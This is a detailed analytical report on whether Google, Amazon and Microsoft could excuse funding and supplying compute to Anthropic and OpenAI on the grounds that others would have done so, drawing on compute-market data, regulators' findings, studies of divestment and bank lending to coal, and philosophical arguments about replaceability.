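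Anthropic's results show that it spent 48 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. If the whole increase came from the higher price of short-term computing, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra, or roughly 50% more than the same machines would have cost under long contracts. The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic was also using its computing more efficiently, or lower, if it used some of the new machines for research.

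Anthropic could afford the short-term computing. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It blamed the loss on the short-term computing and on $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. A company with less cash could have struggled to pay such prices for long.

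The SpaceX capacity is also insecure, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027. Most of Anthropic's conditional capacity will not arrive until later, so a cancellation by SpaceX could leave it short. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short contract term.

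SpaceX told US regulators that losing Anthropic would not hurt it much. It said it could easily move the machines to other customers because frontier computing was scarce, or use them for its own models. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, since it was arguing that it did not need to publish the contracts. But its claim fits the rest of the evidence that a supplier could find another customer much more easily than a large customer could find another supplier.

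The shortage makes a hyperscaler harder for Anthropic to replace, so a refusal would slow Anthropic down. But the hyperscaler would probably sell the same machines to another lab or use them for its own models, so a refusal might do little to slow AI development as a whole. Google could say with some confidence that its TPUs would have been busy whatever it decided about Anthropic, but this version of the replaceability defence doesn't show that someone else would have supplied Anthropic.

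### How replaceable Google and Amazon were

The table grades each decision on the same four dimensions as Microsoft's decisions about OpenAI. The grades for 2026 separate money from compute.

| Decision | Another backer? | How soon? | How much? | On what terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2023: up to $2 billion, and compute | Likely, Amazon | Up to a year for the extra money | Perhaps half or more | More dependence on Amazon and its chips |
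| Amazon, September 2023: up to $4 billion, and compute | Likely, Google | Weeks for some money, longer for the rest | Perhaps half | More dependence on Google and its chips |
| Google, 2026: money | Almost certain, financial investors | Weeks or months | Probably all | Fewer conditions |
| Google, 2026: compute | Partly | Months for some, a year or more for most | A minority at first | Higher prices, and some of it still on Google's chips |
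| Amazon, 2026: money | Almost certain, financial investors | Weeks or months | Probably all | Fewer conditions |
| Amazon, 2026: compute | Partly | Months for some, a year or more for most | More than for Google, but not all | Higher prices and shorter contracts |

Google and Amazon were about equally replaceable in 2023, but for different reasons. Amazon promised twice as much, so its replacement would have had to find more money. By the time Google made its promise, Anthropic already had Amazon as a large new backer and was less likely to run out of money. Google therefore had more reason in October than Amazon had in September to think Anthropic would manage without it.

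In 2026 Amazon's compute was probably somewhat easier to replace than Google's. Anthropic's minimum spending averages about $11 billion a year with Amazon and about $17 billion with Google, and fewer of Anthropic's other suppliers seem to rely on Amazon's chips. Replacing Amazon's compute still would not have been easy, because Anthropic would have been looking for it in the same market where it had just paid so much for short-term computing.

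The 2023 grades are much less certain than those for 2026. Anthropic's filings list the deals it signed, but not the offers it turned down. Musk's lawsuit made public OpenAI's emails about possible investors, but no lawsuit has done the same for Anthropic's. Emails from September 2023 showing whether Google offered or declined to match Amazon would settle most of the question.

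## Measurements of how many firms can supply frontier-scale compute

About three companies could supply a frontier lab with compute in 2019, and six or seven could in 2026. Almost none of them had enough idle machines in 2023 or 2026 to replace a hyperscaler at short notice. A lab that lost its supplier would have found several companies willing to build for it, but would probably have waited a year or more for most of the machines. Its old supplier could have rented the freed machines to other customers or given them to its own AI researchers.

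### What a frontier-scale supplier needs

A supplier needs chips, buildings, electricity, fast networks, skilled engineers and credit, in amounts that grow every year. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Few companies publish how long they wait for chips or a grid connection, so the best evidence on timing is how long whole projects have taken.

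Chips were the obvious shortage in 2023. Some developers waited months to rent AI servers from the big cloud companies, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report. One developer told reporters that it was "literally not possible to get access" without an existing contract or payment in advance. A supplier can design its own chips to depend less on Nvidia, but that takes years. In 2015, Amazon bought the company that designs its chips, eight years before Anthropic agreed to train on them.

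Data centre buildings and their electricity supply take longer to obtain than chips. The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started, and it expects one of the five largest planned sites to be finished in 2027 and the other four in 2028. A company that started from scratch at the end of 2026 would probably finish a site of that size after 2028.

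A supplier can save time by putting chips into a building that already has power, but Epoch AI notes that installing them after delivery can still take weeks or months. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so the supplier must also link them with much faster networks than ordinary cloud customers need.

Credit has been less of an obstacle. A case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute. But Anthropic is an unusually attractive customer, and a builder with a weaker one would find it harder to borrow.

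### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI converts every chip into the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same number of operations. The table uses its estimates for Google, the five companies together and China. The other rows are calculated by subtraction.

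| Owner, end of 2025 | Share of world AI compute | Millions of H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 5 |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 46% | 9 |
| Chinese companies | 5% | 1 |
| Everyone else | 24% | 5 |

OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at that date, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Google would have had to use about a third of its machines to take over all of OpenAI's computing. All the chips that Chinese companies had officially bought would not have been enough to do so. The chips in the "everyone else" row would be enough in total to supply both labs, but they are spread across dozens of small cloud companies, governments, research laboratories and other businesses.

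These estimates have wide margins of error. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's use between 1.25 million and 2.2 million H100 equivalents. Two chips with the same H100 rating can also perform differently on the same task. The ranking of owners is more reliable than their exact shares because the gaps between owners are large.

Epoch AI calculated from the same data that the five companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Companies outside the five probably still owned many more chips by the end of that period, since the world's total was growing so fast. But a lab looking for a supplier outside the hyperscalers had a smaller share of the market to choose from.

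### What the largest companies spend

Capital spending, the money a company puts into long-lived equipment and buildings, is a rough guide to which firms can supply frontier-scale compute. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the figures for the four biggest spenders, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the quarterly figure for Microsoft.

| Capital spending, in billions of dollars | July to September 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
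|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210.2 | 720–740 |

In those three months the four companies spent almost twice as much as Microsoft, Google and Amazon had put into OpenAI and Anthropic since 2019. Not all of this spending was for AI. Amazon, for example, spent about $51 billion on its cloud business and presumably much of the rest on its shops and warehouses.

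Hyperscalers were spending far less at the time of the early investments. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their total at $97 billion in 2020, $154 billion in 2023 and $777 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is higher than Fitzgerald's, probably because Vanguard counts more companies. The eightfold rise since 2020 means that a supplier able to serve a leading lab then would need far more equipment to do so now. It also suggests that the hyperscalers could have built much more in 2020 if they had believed then, as they did later, that AI was worth the money.

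Even these companies may be approaching a limit on what they can spend. Fitzgerald found that the four together had $62 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Analysts at Moody's, which rates companies' debts, warned that spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at all four, as well as at Oracle and CoreWeave, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. A company already borrowing to build for its own customers is less likely to add a gigawatt for a lab that a rival has turned away.

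### Oracle, Meta, SpaceX and the neoclouds

Oracle is the most obvious alternative to the three hyperscalers that fund the labs, because it mainly rents out its AI chips. But it is already OpenAI's largest supplier by contract value, and financing the largest of those contracts took more than a year. Oracle could more easily supply Anthropic than replace another of OpenAI's suppliers.

Meta owns enough chips to supply a lab but, as of early 2026, had no cloud division to rent them out. Its own AI researchers used the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025. Meta also rents machines from Google and CoreWeave, so it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for compute.

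SpaceX has changed from a user of AI chips into a supplier, renting machines to Anthropic and Google. Its Colossus 2 site was the second largest in the world in November 2026, with about 946 megawatts. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and still needed more, which suggests that little was idle.

Neoclouds are more numerous but much smaller. The largest, CoreWeave, had 850 megawatts of working data centres at the end of 2025, less than half of what OpenAI was using. Epoch AI lists Nebius, Nscale and Lambda among the other large ones and thinks there are at least dozens more.

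Many neoclouds also depend on the companies they might replace. Microsoft rents computing from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus. If Microsoft had refused to supply a lab, CoreWeave would have had few machines to offer it, because Microsoft was already using most of them. The lab would have needed Microsoft to give some up, or CoreWeave to build more.

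CoreWeave also relies on Nvidia, which supplies its chips and owns some of its shares. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. Such support makes it easier for a neocloud to borrow and build, which increases the number of possible suppliers but also gives Nvidia influence over which of them grow.

Governments outside the United States have tried to build national supplies of AI computing. According to Epoch AI, these projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but private companies seem to own most of the machines. Some of those companies are neoclouds, so adding the projects to a list of neoclouds would count some suppliers twice. Sovereign funds such as Singapore's GIC and Abu Dhabi's MGX have so far been more useful to the labs as sources of money than as owners of spare chips.

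### What the regulators found about dependence

The FTC and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied whether the partnerships might harm competition. Neither tried to estimate who else would have supplied the labs, but their findings on dependence are relevant because a lab that depends heavily on one company would have trouble replacing it.

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about the three partnerships. Staff found that the cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and computing for the two labs, and that the labs may have had few alternatives. Contracts made it harder for the labs to leave. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years.

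Changing chips also takes work. Nvidia's CUDA software runs only on Nvidia chips, and the software for Amazon's Trainium runs only on Amazon's chips, so a lab that switches must rewrite the code that controls the chips directly.

As an example of slow switching, FTC staff noted that OpenAI still seemed to be moving to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after it signed with Microsoft. The evidence is weak because it is a message attached to one change in the public code for GPT-2, which was an old model by then. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Microsoft's machines well before December 2020, so its most important work must have moved faster.

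Some of the FTC's evidence helps the hyperscalers' case. At least one wanted its partnership partly to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips. This suggests cloud companies were competing to supply the labs, and that a rival might have welcomed a lab that another company turned away. The FTC did not collect documents from Oracle, CoreWeave or other possible suppliers, so its study cannot show how many such rivals there were.

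The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019, which Microsoft accepted. The CMA called the influence strong but decided that it fell short of control, partly because OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for compute after Microsoft loosened its exclusivity in January 2025. The law firm Macfarlanes quotes the CMA as saying that the changes might reduce Microsoft's ability to use compute "to exert pressure on OpenAI". This fits the evidence that Microsoft was harder to replace before 2025 than afterwards. But the influence also came from Microsoft's investment and its rights to OpenAI's technology, so it is an imperfect measure of OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for compute.

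Anthropic was freer to use other suppliers. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes Amazon's supply deal as non-exclusive. The CMA closed that case without deciding whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's British sales were below £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any British market was below 25%. In the Google case, according to the law firm Weil, the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy, mainly because its supply and sales deals were also non-exclusive.

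Non-exclusive contracts make it easier for a lab to look for a replacement supplier, but they don't guarantee that one will have chips available. Anthropic was free to buy from anyone in 2026 and still paid high prices for short-term compute.

### How many companies could have replaced a supplier

The counts below are rough judgements, since nobody seems to have published a year-by-year list of which suppliers were able, willing and had spare capacity. A company counts as "able" if it could have delivered computing on the scale a leading lab needed within about a year, and as "willing" if there are signs it would have sold that computing to a lab it didn't own. It had "spare capacity" if it could have delivered the computing within three months without taking machines from another user.

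| | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale needed | One of the world's five largest known supercomputers | About 100,000 H100s | At least one gigawatt |
| Able | 3 to 5 | 3 to 6 | 6 or 7 |
| Willing | 1 to 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 or 6 |
| With spare capacity | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

In 2019, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could all have built a supercomputer on the scale of the one Microsoft built for OpenAI, and perhaps Facebook and IBM could have too. Microsoft said in 2020 that its machine was one of the five largest publicly known supercomputers, and in 2023 that nobody had built a larger one in a public cloud up to that time. If so, no rival cloud already had an equivalent. Microsoft is the only company known to have been willing to build one for OpenAI, though Google was already renting OpenAI ordinary machines and Amazon had done so earlier.

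By 2023 Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave might also have reached the necessary scale, about what OpenAI was using at the end of that year. All but Meta rented out machines. The count of zero firms with spare capacity is based on the waiting lists at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Those companies could still find machines for a favoured customer, as Amazon did for Anthropic in September 2023, but other customers then waited longer.

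Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX and Meta can supply frontier-scale compute in 2026, and CoreWeave possibly can too. According to Epoch AI, five of these companies have owned the world's largest AI data centre at some point since August 2024, so no single company has an ability the others lack. SpaceX came closest to having spare capacity when it rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026. That site probably draws well under half a gigawatt.

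Microsoft and Amazon told investors in 2024 that demand for their cloud services exceeded what they could supply. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported the same of Microsoft, Amazon and Google in March 2026, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, repeated it that October. Executives who are spending so much have a reason to tell investors that customers are waiting for capacity. Anthropic's bill for short-term computing is better evidence of a shortage, because a buyer would not pay so much more if cheaper machines were available.

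The table overstates the number of real replacements because it includes companies that already supply the lab. By 2026 OpenAI was buying from every company on the "willing" list except SpaceX, whose owner, Musk, had been suing OpenAI since 2024. If Microsoft had refused to supply more, OpenAI would have had to ask its other suppliers for extra machines, and those suppliers were already short of machines.

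### How the definitions change the counts

The number of firms that qualify depends most on the scale required. If a replacement in 2026 had to provide only 100,000 H100s, the scale used for 2023, several more neoclouds would probably qualify. If it had to match everything OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, about 1.9 gigawatts, it is doubtful that any company could do so within a year without taking machines from existing users. A company can therefore be large enough to supply a growing lab one year and too small the next.

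More firms could supply frontier-scale compute with a longer deadline. Probably none could supply a large lab within three months, but within three years a company with good credit could buy land, power and chips, and several newcomers might join the list.

The number of firms that could supply a frontier lab also rises if several suppliers can share the work. A lab needs an enormous site mainly for its largest training runs, which use a small part of its computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split about evenly between research and serving customers, and that most of the research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments and customers' requests can run at many smaller sites. Five neoclouds, each with a fifth of the machines, could replace much of a hyperscaler's supply, although the lab would have to manage five contracts and possibly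 several kinds of chip.

The number of willing companies depends on what they are asked to do. In 2019 Microsoft was the only company known to have been willing to provide both the machine and $1 billion. A company might rent machines to a lab that can pay full price but not to one that needs a discount. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic could pay, so more suppliers were willing to serve them.

### Where refused chips would go

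If a hyperscaler refuses a lab when other suppliers have idle machines, the lab moves to another supplier and little changes. If every supplier is full, the lab has too little compute for a while and another user takes the machines it was refused, as SpaceX expected would happen with its own machines if it lost Anthropic.

At least one of the funders understood this at the time. According to the FTC, it noted in an internal document that it could resell the equipment it built for its partner lab, or use it internally, if the lab ran out of money. The company was explaining why its financial risk was limited, but the same reasoning applies if it had refused to supply the lab. It had good grounds to expect its machines to be used either way.

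How much this affects the race depends on who gets the chips. The five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, and the labs at Meta and SpaceX) used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, or roughly 30% of the world total. Epoch AI also concluded that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs. Much of the rest is used to select ads and posts, run AI features in search engines, or serve ordinary businesses.

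If a hyperscaler had refused OpenAI 100,000 H100s at that date and other users had taken them in proportion to what they already used, the other four labs would have got about 24,000. Frontier development would have lost the other 76,000. The true loss would probably have been smaller, because frontier labs are among the most eager buyers of chips and can pay more than most. If the four labs had taken three quarters of the refused chips, the loss would have been 25,000.

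A hyperscaler may also keep the compute for itself. At least one cloud company in the FTC study saw its partnership as an alternative to developing its own models, and its executives agreed that paying for both did not make sense. If that company had refused the lab, it might have put the money and chips into its own models. Total spending on frontier AI would then have stayed about the same, but a less experienced team would have used the money, much as Microsoft's own researchers would have in 2019.

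A rich lab can outbid smaller customers for the machines that remain, as Anthropic seems to have done in 2026. In 2023 one cloud company in the FTC study wrote in an internal document that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. When a supplier refuses a rich lab, some of the loss may therefore fall on start-ups and universities, and the lab may lose mostly money. A lab with little cash, like OpenAI in 2019, could not have outbid other customers.

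This assumes that chips and power limit how much the hyperscalers build. If customer demand were the limit instead, a hyperscaler that refused a lab would have idle machines and would order fewer the next year. The shortage has lasted since at least 2023, so a funder could reasonably have expected it to continue for a year or two but not indefinitely.

When Amazon signed its deal with Anthropic in September 2023, it knew how long its own customers were waiting for AI servers. It had good reason to believe that other customers would use its chips if it turned Anthropic down, but much less reason to believe that another company had enough idle chips for Anthropic.

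## Studies of whether withdrawn capital is replaced in other industries

When investors sell a company's shares in protest, the company usually loses almost nothing, because other people buy the shares. But a company often borrows and invests less when its main banks stop lending to it. Finance researchers have measured both effects, mostly in coal and other polluting industries.

The studies' results differ largely because the number of other funders able and willing to step in varies. On this evidence, the cash that Google and Amazon gave Anthropic in 2026 was easy to replace. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI and the supply of compute in every year since seem harder to replace, like a loan to a coal company that few other banks will lend to.

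### Selling shares on the stock market

When someone sells a share in a coal company, the buyer pays the seller, so the company neither gains nor loses cash. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) explains how the sale can still affect the company through its cost of capital, the return that investors expect in exchange for their money. The seller may have to accept a lower price to attract a buyer. The buyer then gets the same future profits for less money, which is a higher return. The company has to offer new investors that higher return too, so some of its projects stop being worthwhile.

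When some investors sell coal shares, the price falls only far enough to persuade others to hold more of them. Those others hesitate mainly because they want to spread their risk. But shares in polluting and clean companies mostly rise and fall together, so swapping one for the other adds little risk. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, that some investors would hold more "dirty" shares "for almost no inducement".

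Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. The estimate is based on investors who avoid the targeted companies holding under 2% of US stock market wealth, about a quarter of companies being targeted, and the returns of targeted and other companies moving together very closely. If a share costs $100 and pays $5 a year forever, its price would fall by about nine cents. A $1 billion project would have to earn about $44,000 more a year. Socially conscious investors would need to own over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

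They also found that joining or leaving the index that the largest social index fund follows had little effect on companies' share prices. This test could miss an effect spread across all polluting companies, because one fund owns only a small part of the market. Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024), in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, cite research that found investors require higher returns from companies with high emissions, so economists still disagree about the size of the effect.

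Berk and van Binsbergen argue more broadly that refusing to fund a profitable project changes little, because there is "an ample supply of other investors to step in". This is close to the factual premise of the replaceability defence. They add that an investor has much more impact by funding a project that others expect to lose money. OpenAI was nearer to this second kind of project in 2019, when it was struggling to find investors, so by their reasoning a funder would have made more difference then.

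Some researchers recommend that concerned investors buy shares and vote instead of selling. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies in a mathematical model in which companies harm outsiders and some investors care about the harm. If most investors care even slightly, voting produces the best outcome for society. Selling shares or boycotting products does so only if everyone cares a lot, since selfish investors can otherwise replace those who leave. If most investors are purely selfish, leaving works better than voting, but neither generally produces the best outcome. A funder could use this model to argue that it does more good by owning shares in a lab than by not investing. That argument is weak for Amazon and Google, whose shares in Anthropic carry no votes.

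### When only some banks refuse

In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, a campaign that pressed banks to stop serving legal but controversial businesses, such as gun sellers, tobacco companies and online gambling sites. Only some banks came under pressure, apparently regardless of how much they lent to these industries, so the campaign worked almost like an experiment. Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Defunding Controversial Industries*, using confidential Federal Reserve records of large banks' business loans over $1 million.

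The banks under pressure cut the credit they offered small and medium-sized firms in these industries by 10%, and ended more of their lending relationships. The firms borrowed from other banks on similar terms, and the average firm's total credit, profitability and investment did not change. Small firms already deep in debt lost a modest amount of credit, while large profitable firms increased theirs, perhaps to protect themselves against losing another bank.

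The records omit the smallest loans, and the campaign took place when credit was fairly easy to get. The researchers also say it is unclear what would have happened if the government had targeted every regulated bank at once. They think such restrictions will fail unless they are broad and coordinated, according to the University of Rochester, where one of them works.

### When most of the main lenders refuse

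Many banks have adopted policies against lending to coal companies since the 2015 Paris climate agreement. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) studied 486 coal companies and 82 banks with such policies. These banks had supplied about 60% of the industry's debt before the policies.

Green and Vallee listed possible types of coal deals and scored each bank's policy from 0 to 1 by the share it banned. The British bank Barclays reached 0.93 and the Japanese bank MUFG 0.14. Green and Vallee then calculated each company's exposure to the policies from its banking relationships before the policies existed. A company that had raised half its debt through each of these two banks would have an exposure of about 0.54 once both policies were at full strength.

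Companies with one standard deviation more exposure issued about 20% less debt a year. After 2015, coal power plants whose owners had one standard deviation more exposure were 41% more likely to close in any given year. Green and Vallee found no clear sign that the companies replaced the lost debt by borrowing from banks without policies or by selling shares.

Green and Vallee's later estimates are somewhat smaller. In September 2024 they put the fall in debt issuance at about 15%, although the calculation closest to their earlier one gives 18%. They also found weak evidence that nonbank lenders had filled part of the gap. They first estimated that the policies had cut carbon emissions by one gigaton, but the published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives 0.62 gigatons.

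When CONSOL Energy, an American coal company, renewed a $400 million credit line, nine of its lenders, including Citibank, Bank of America and JPMorgan, left and took about $280 million with them. Five smaller banks joined and four existing lenders raised their commitments, which replaced about $140 million, or half of the loss. Green and Vallee chose this case to illustrate their argument, so it may not be typical.

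The study's main weakness is that five banks account for 88% of the weight in the main estimate. If something other than the banks' policies hurt those banks' coal clients, the estimate would be wrong. Green and Vallee give a good partial answer by showing that, among banks lending to the same company in the same year, those with strict policies cut lending more. A fall in the company's own demand for loans would not explain that difference.

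Their data also end in 2021. Banks' coal financing has since risen again, according to *Three Years After Glasgow*, a report by the campaign group Stand.earth. Four of the five largest Chinese coal lenders increased their financing between 2022 and 2024, while Japanese banks cut theirs by about a third. Chinese banks lend almost entirely to Chinese coal companies, so their increased lending does little for a company elsewhere that has lost its lenders. A bank's refusal to lend can therefore hurt one company while the industry as a whole keeps growing.

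### When banks make broader climate promises

Kacperczyk and Peydró studied a less direct kind of refusal. Starting in 2015, 27 banks joined the Science Based Targets initiative, whose members promise to bring their emissions into line with climate goals. Using data on 2,216 companies worldwide from 2013 to 2018, the researchers compared those that had borrowed from one of these banks between 2000 and 2012 with those that had not. They tested whether heavy polluters fared worse after their banks joined.

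Among companies with ties to these banks, emissions one standard deviation higher (more than ten times as much carbon) meant 5.5% less total debt, 10.4% less bank debt and 4% less investment. The companies did not replace the lost funding with loans from other banks, bonds or new shares. These estimates come from the August 2026 revision, which the *Review of Financial Studies* has accepted.

The companies' emissions did not fall in response, although their environmental ratings improved, mostly through better communication. Their profitability rose, which suggests that they dropped projects with low or distant returns. An AI lab that lost funding might likewise cut safety research, which is slow to earn returns, before it cut products. If so, refusing to invest could slow a lab but also make it less careful.

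Kacperczyk and Peydró's result is less secure than Green and Vallee's in one respect. When Kacperczyk and Peydró compare only companies within the same narrow industry, the effect stays about the same size but is no longer statistically significant, so part of it may come from banks moving money between industries. Some of the gap also reflects clean companies borrowing more, since the cleanest fifth ended up with 15% more debt relative to the dirtiest fifth. The banks chose to join, and the paper accepts that they may have been more worried about the financial risks of polluting companies.

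### How many funders were left

| Study | Who refused | Change for the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen | Investors with under 2% of US stock market wealth | Cost of capital changed by 0.44 basis points |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | Some large US banks | Total credit unchanged for most |
| Kacperczyk and Peydró | 27 banks, on average 7.5% of a company's past lenders | Total debt 5.5% lower, investment 4% lower |
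| Green and Vallee | Banks that had supplied 60% of coal debt | New debt 15% to 20% lower a year |

The last two effects are not directly comparable, because one is a fall in a company's total debt and the other is a fall in its annual borrowing. Even so, the companies in the table did worst where most of their usual funders refused to fund them. Green and Vallee explain the contrast with Operation Choke Point the same way, since few banks refused in that case and the rest had no objection to taking the business.

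Kacperczyk and Peydró's result fits this explanation less well, since over 90% of a typical company's past lenders had made no promise. One reason may be that the 27 banks were unusually active, taking part in about 80% of the loans studied. Another may be that changing lenders is hard. Gözlügöl (2025), in *Credit Substitution in Sustainable Finance*, argues that companies can often replace one source of credit with another, but that switching is harder for smaller companies, whose existing banks know things about them that a new bank would have to learn. A count of possible lenders therefore overstates how many will lend.

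Funders that promise to refuse funding may also change their minds. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had about 140 member banks in 2024, and the 120 that remained in October 2025 voted to stop its work.

### Which case an AI deal resembles

Anthropic's November 2026 listing is the AI deal closest to the stock market case. Many other investors wanted the shares Google bought, although Google's money went to Anthropic rather than to a previous shareholder.

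Amazon's 2023 investment in Anthropic is closer to Operation Choke Point, because Google was already an investor and had no objection to investing more. But the firms that lost a bank in 2013 could choose among many others, while Anthropic had perhaps two or three companies that could offer both cash and enough compute. If Google had also refused, Anthropic would have had far fewer alternatives than those firms did.

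OpenAI in 2019 was more like the coal companies. It needed a large sum for a long project, and investors needed technical knowledge to judge whether it would work. The coal policies hit small companies hardest, and OpenAI was small and had very little revenue. Its position may have been worse in one way, because CONSOL had existing lenders willing to increase their commitments.

The coal studies measure the effect of many refusals at once, so a defender of Microsoft could object that they don't show what a single refusal would do. The objection is fair for money, since one bank leaving the coal business would probably have changed little, but it is weaker for compute. If three to five companies could have built the supercomputer OpenAI needed, a refusal by Microsoft alone would have removed between a fifth and a third of them.

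Other companies might also have been more willing to fund OpenAI than banks were to fund coal. Banks were leaving coal partly because most of them faced public pressure, and some of their clients were in decline. If Microsoft had refused to fund OpenAI because of the risks of AI, Amazon would not necessarily have shared its worries. A cloud company also gains a large customer when it funds a lab, whereas a bank mainly earns interest and fees. Relying on the coal studies could therefore lead us to overestimate how hard it would have been to replace Microsoft's cash.

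### What loans to coal companies cannot show about AI labs

Coal companies are established borrowers, with mines, power plants and repayment records that a new lender can check, whereas frontier labs were new when the hyperscalers first backed them. A new company may be harder to fund because it has little collateral, or easier because investors hope it will grow enormously. Studies of established borrowers cannot show which was true of OpenAI in 2019 or Anthropic in 2023.

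The studies also cover loans and shares that came without equipment. Gözlügöl treats credit as something like a commodity, because a company can do the same things with one lender's money as with another's. Compute is much less interchangeable. A strategic partner is more like a bank that also owns the railway to a coal mine. If that bank pulled out, the mine could find another lender and still have no way to move its coal.

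## Philosophical arguments on whether replaceability lessens blame

Even if another company would have funded the lab at about the same time and on similar terms, the replaceability defence still depends on the moral premise that a funder deserves less blame if someone else would have done the same. Philosophers have debated this premise since at least the 1970s, mostly using examples about weapons, killings and runaway vehicles.

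The defence that someone else would have funded the labs is most plausible as an argument that the funding was not wrong, at least for people who judge acts only by their results. It is a much weaker argument against blame, because a company that ignored a serious risk was careless whether or not a rival was ready to invest. The defence is also harder for a hyperscaler to use than for an ordinary employee, since a hyperscaler's refusal might change what others do.

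### If only results matter

Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that the research should not happen but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he refuses. Glover notes that if this excuse works, it also works for a hired killer or a police torturer, because someone will always take those jobs too. Few people would accept it from a torturer, but consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, find it hard to refute because accepting and refusing the job seem to have the same results.

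A common response is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If every cloud company had refused to fund frontier labs, the race might have been slower. Glover, drawing on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, thought this response failed because a fair version of the question has to include every fact that affects the results, including the fact that another scientist would take the job. The question then becomes what would happen if scientists accepted jobs that equally good scientists would otherwise have taken, and not much would change. Ignoring what others will do can be disastrous. A country that disarms because it would be good if every country disarmed may be destroyed by a neighbour that kept its weapons. Similarly, if a hyperscaler refuses to fund a lab because every hyperscaler ought to refuse, a competitor may fund it instead.

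Glover thought consequentialists could respond better by pointing to the decision's side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful research, while the person who takes it might never have done so. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works slowly must deceive his employer every day, and this habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life.

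These side effects do not always settle the matter. They may be too small to count for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offer, but a refusal by someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell could have mattered a lot.

Hyperscalers are more like Russell than like the obscure scientist. If Microsoft had refused OpenAI in 2019 and said publicly that the risks were too great, governments and other investors would have noticed. A quiet refusal on grounds of cost, like Microsoft's refusal to supply more computing in 2018, does not alert anyone to the risks. The argument from side effects therefore supports refusing openly and on principle, but gives a company little reason to think a private refusal would have helped.

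Glover also described "spirals", in which one act influences other people, whose acts then influence still more. For example, when some people sell a currency, confidence falls and others sell too. A famous investor can start a spiral of investment by making a lab look safe to back. An equally famous replacement would have started the same spiral, though, so this objection works best against a funder whose likely replacement was less well known.

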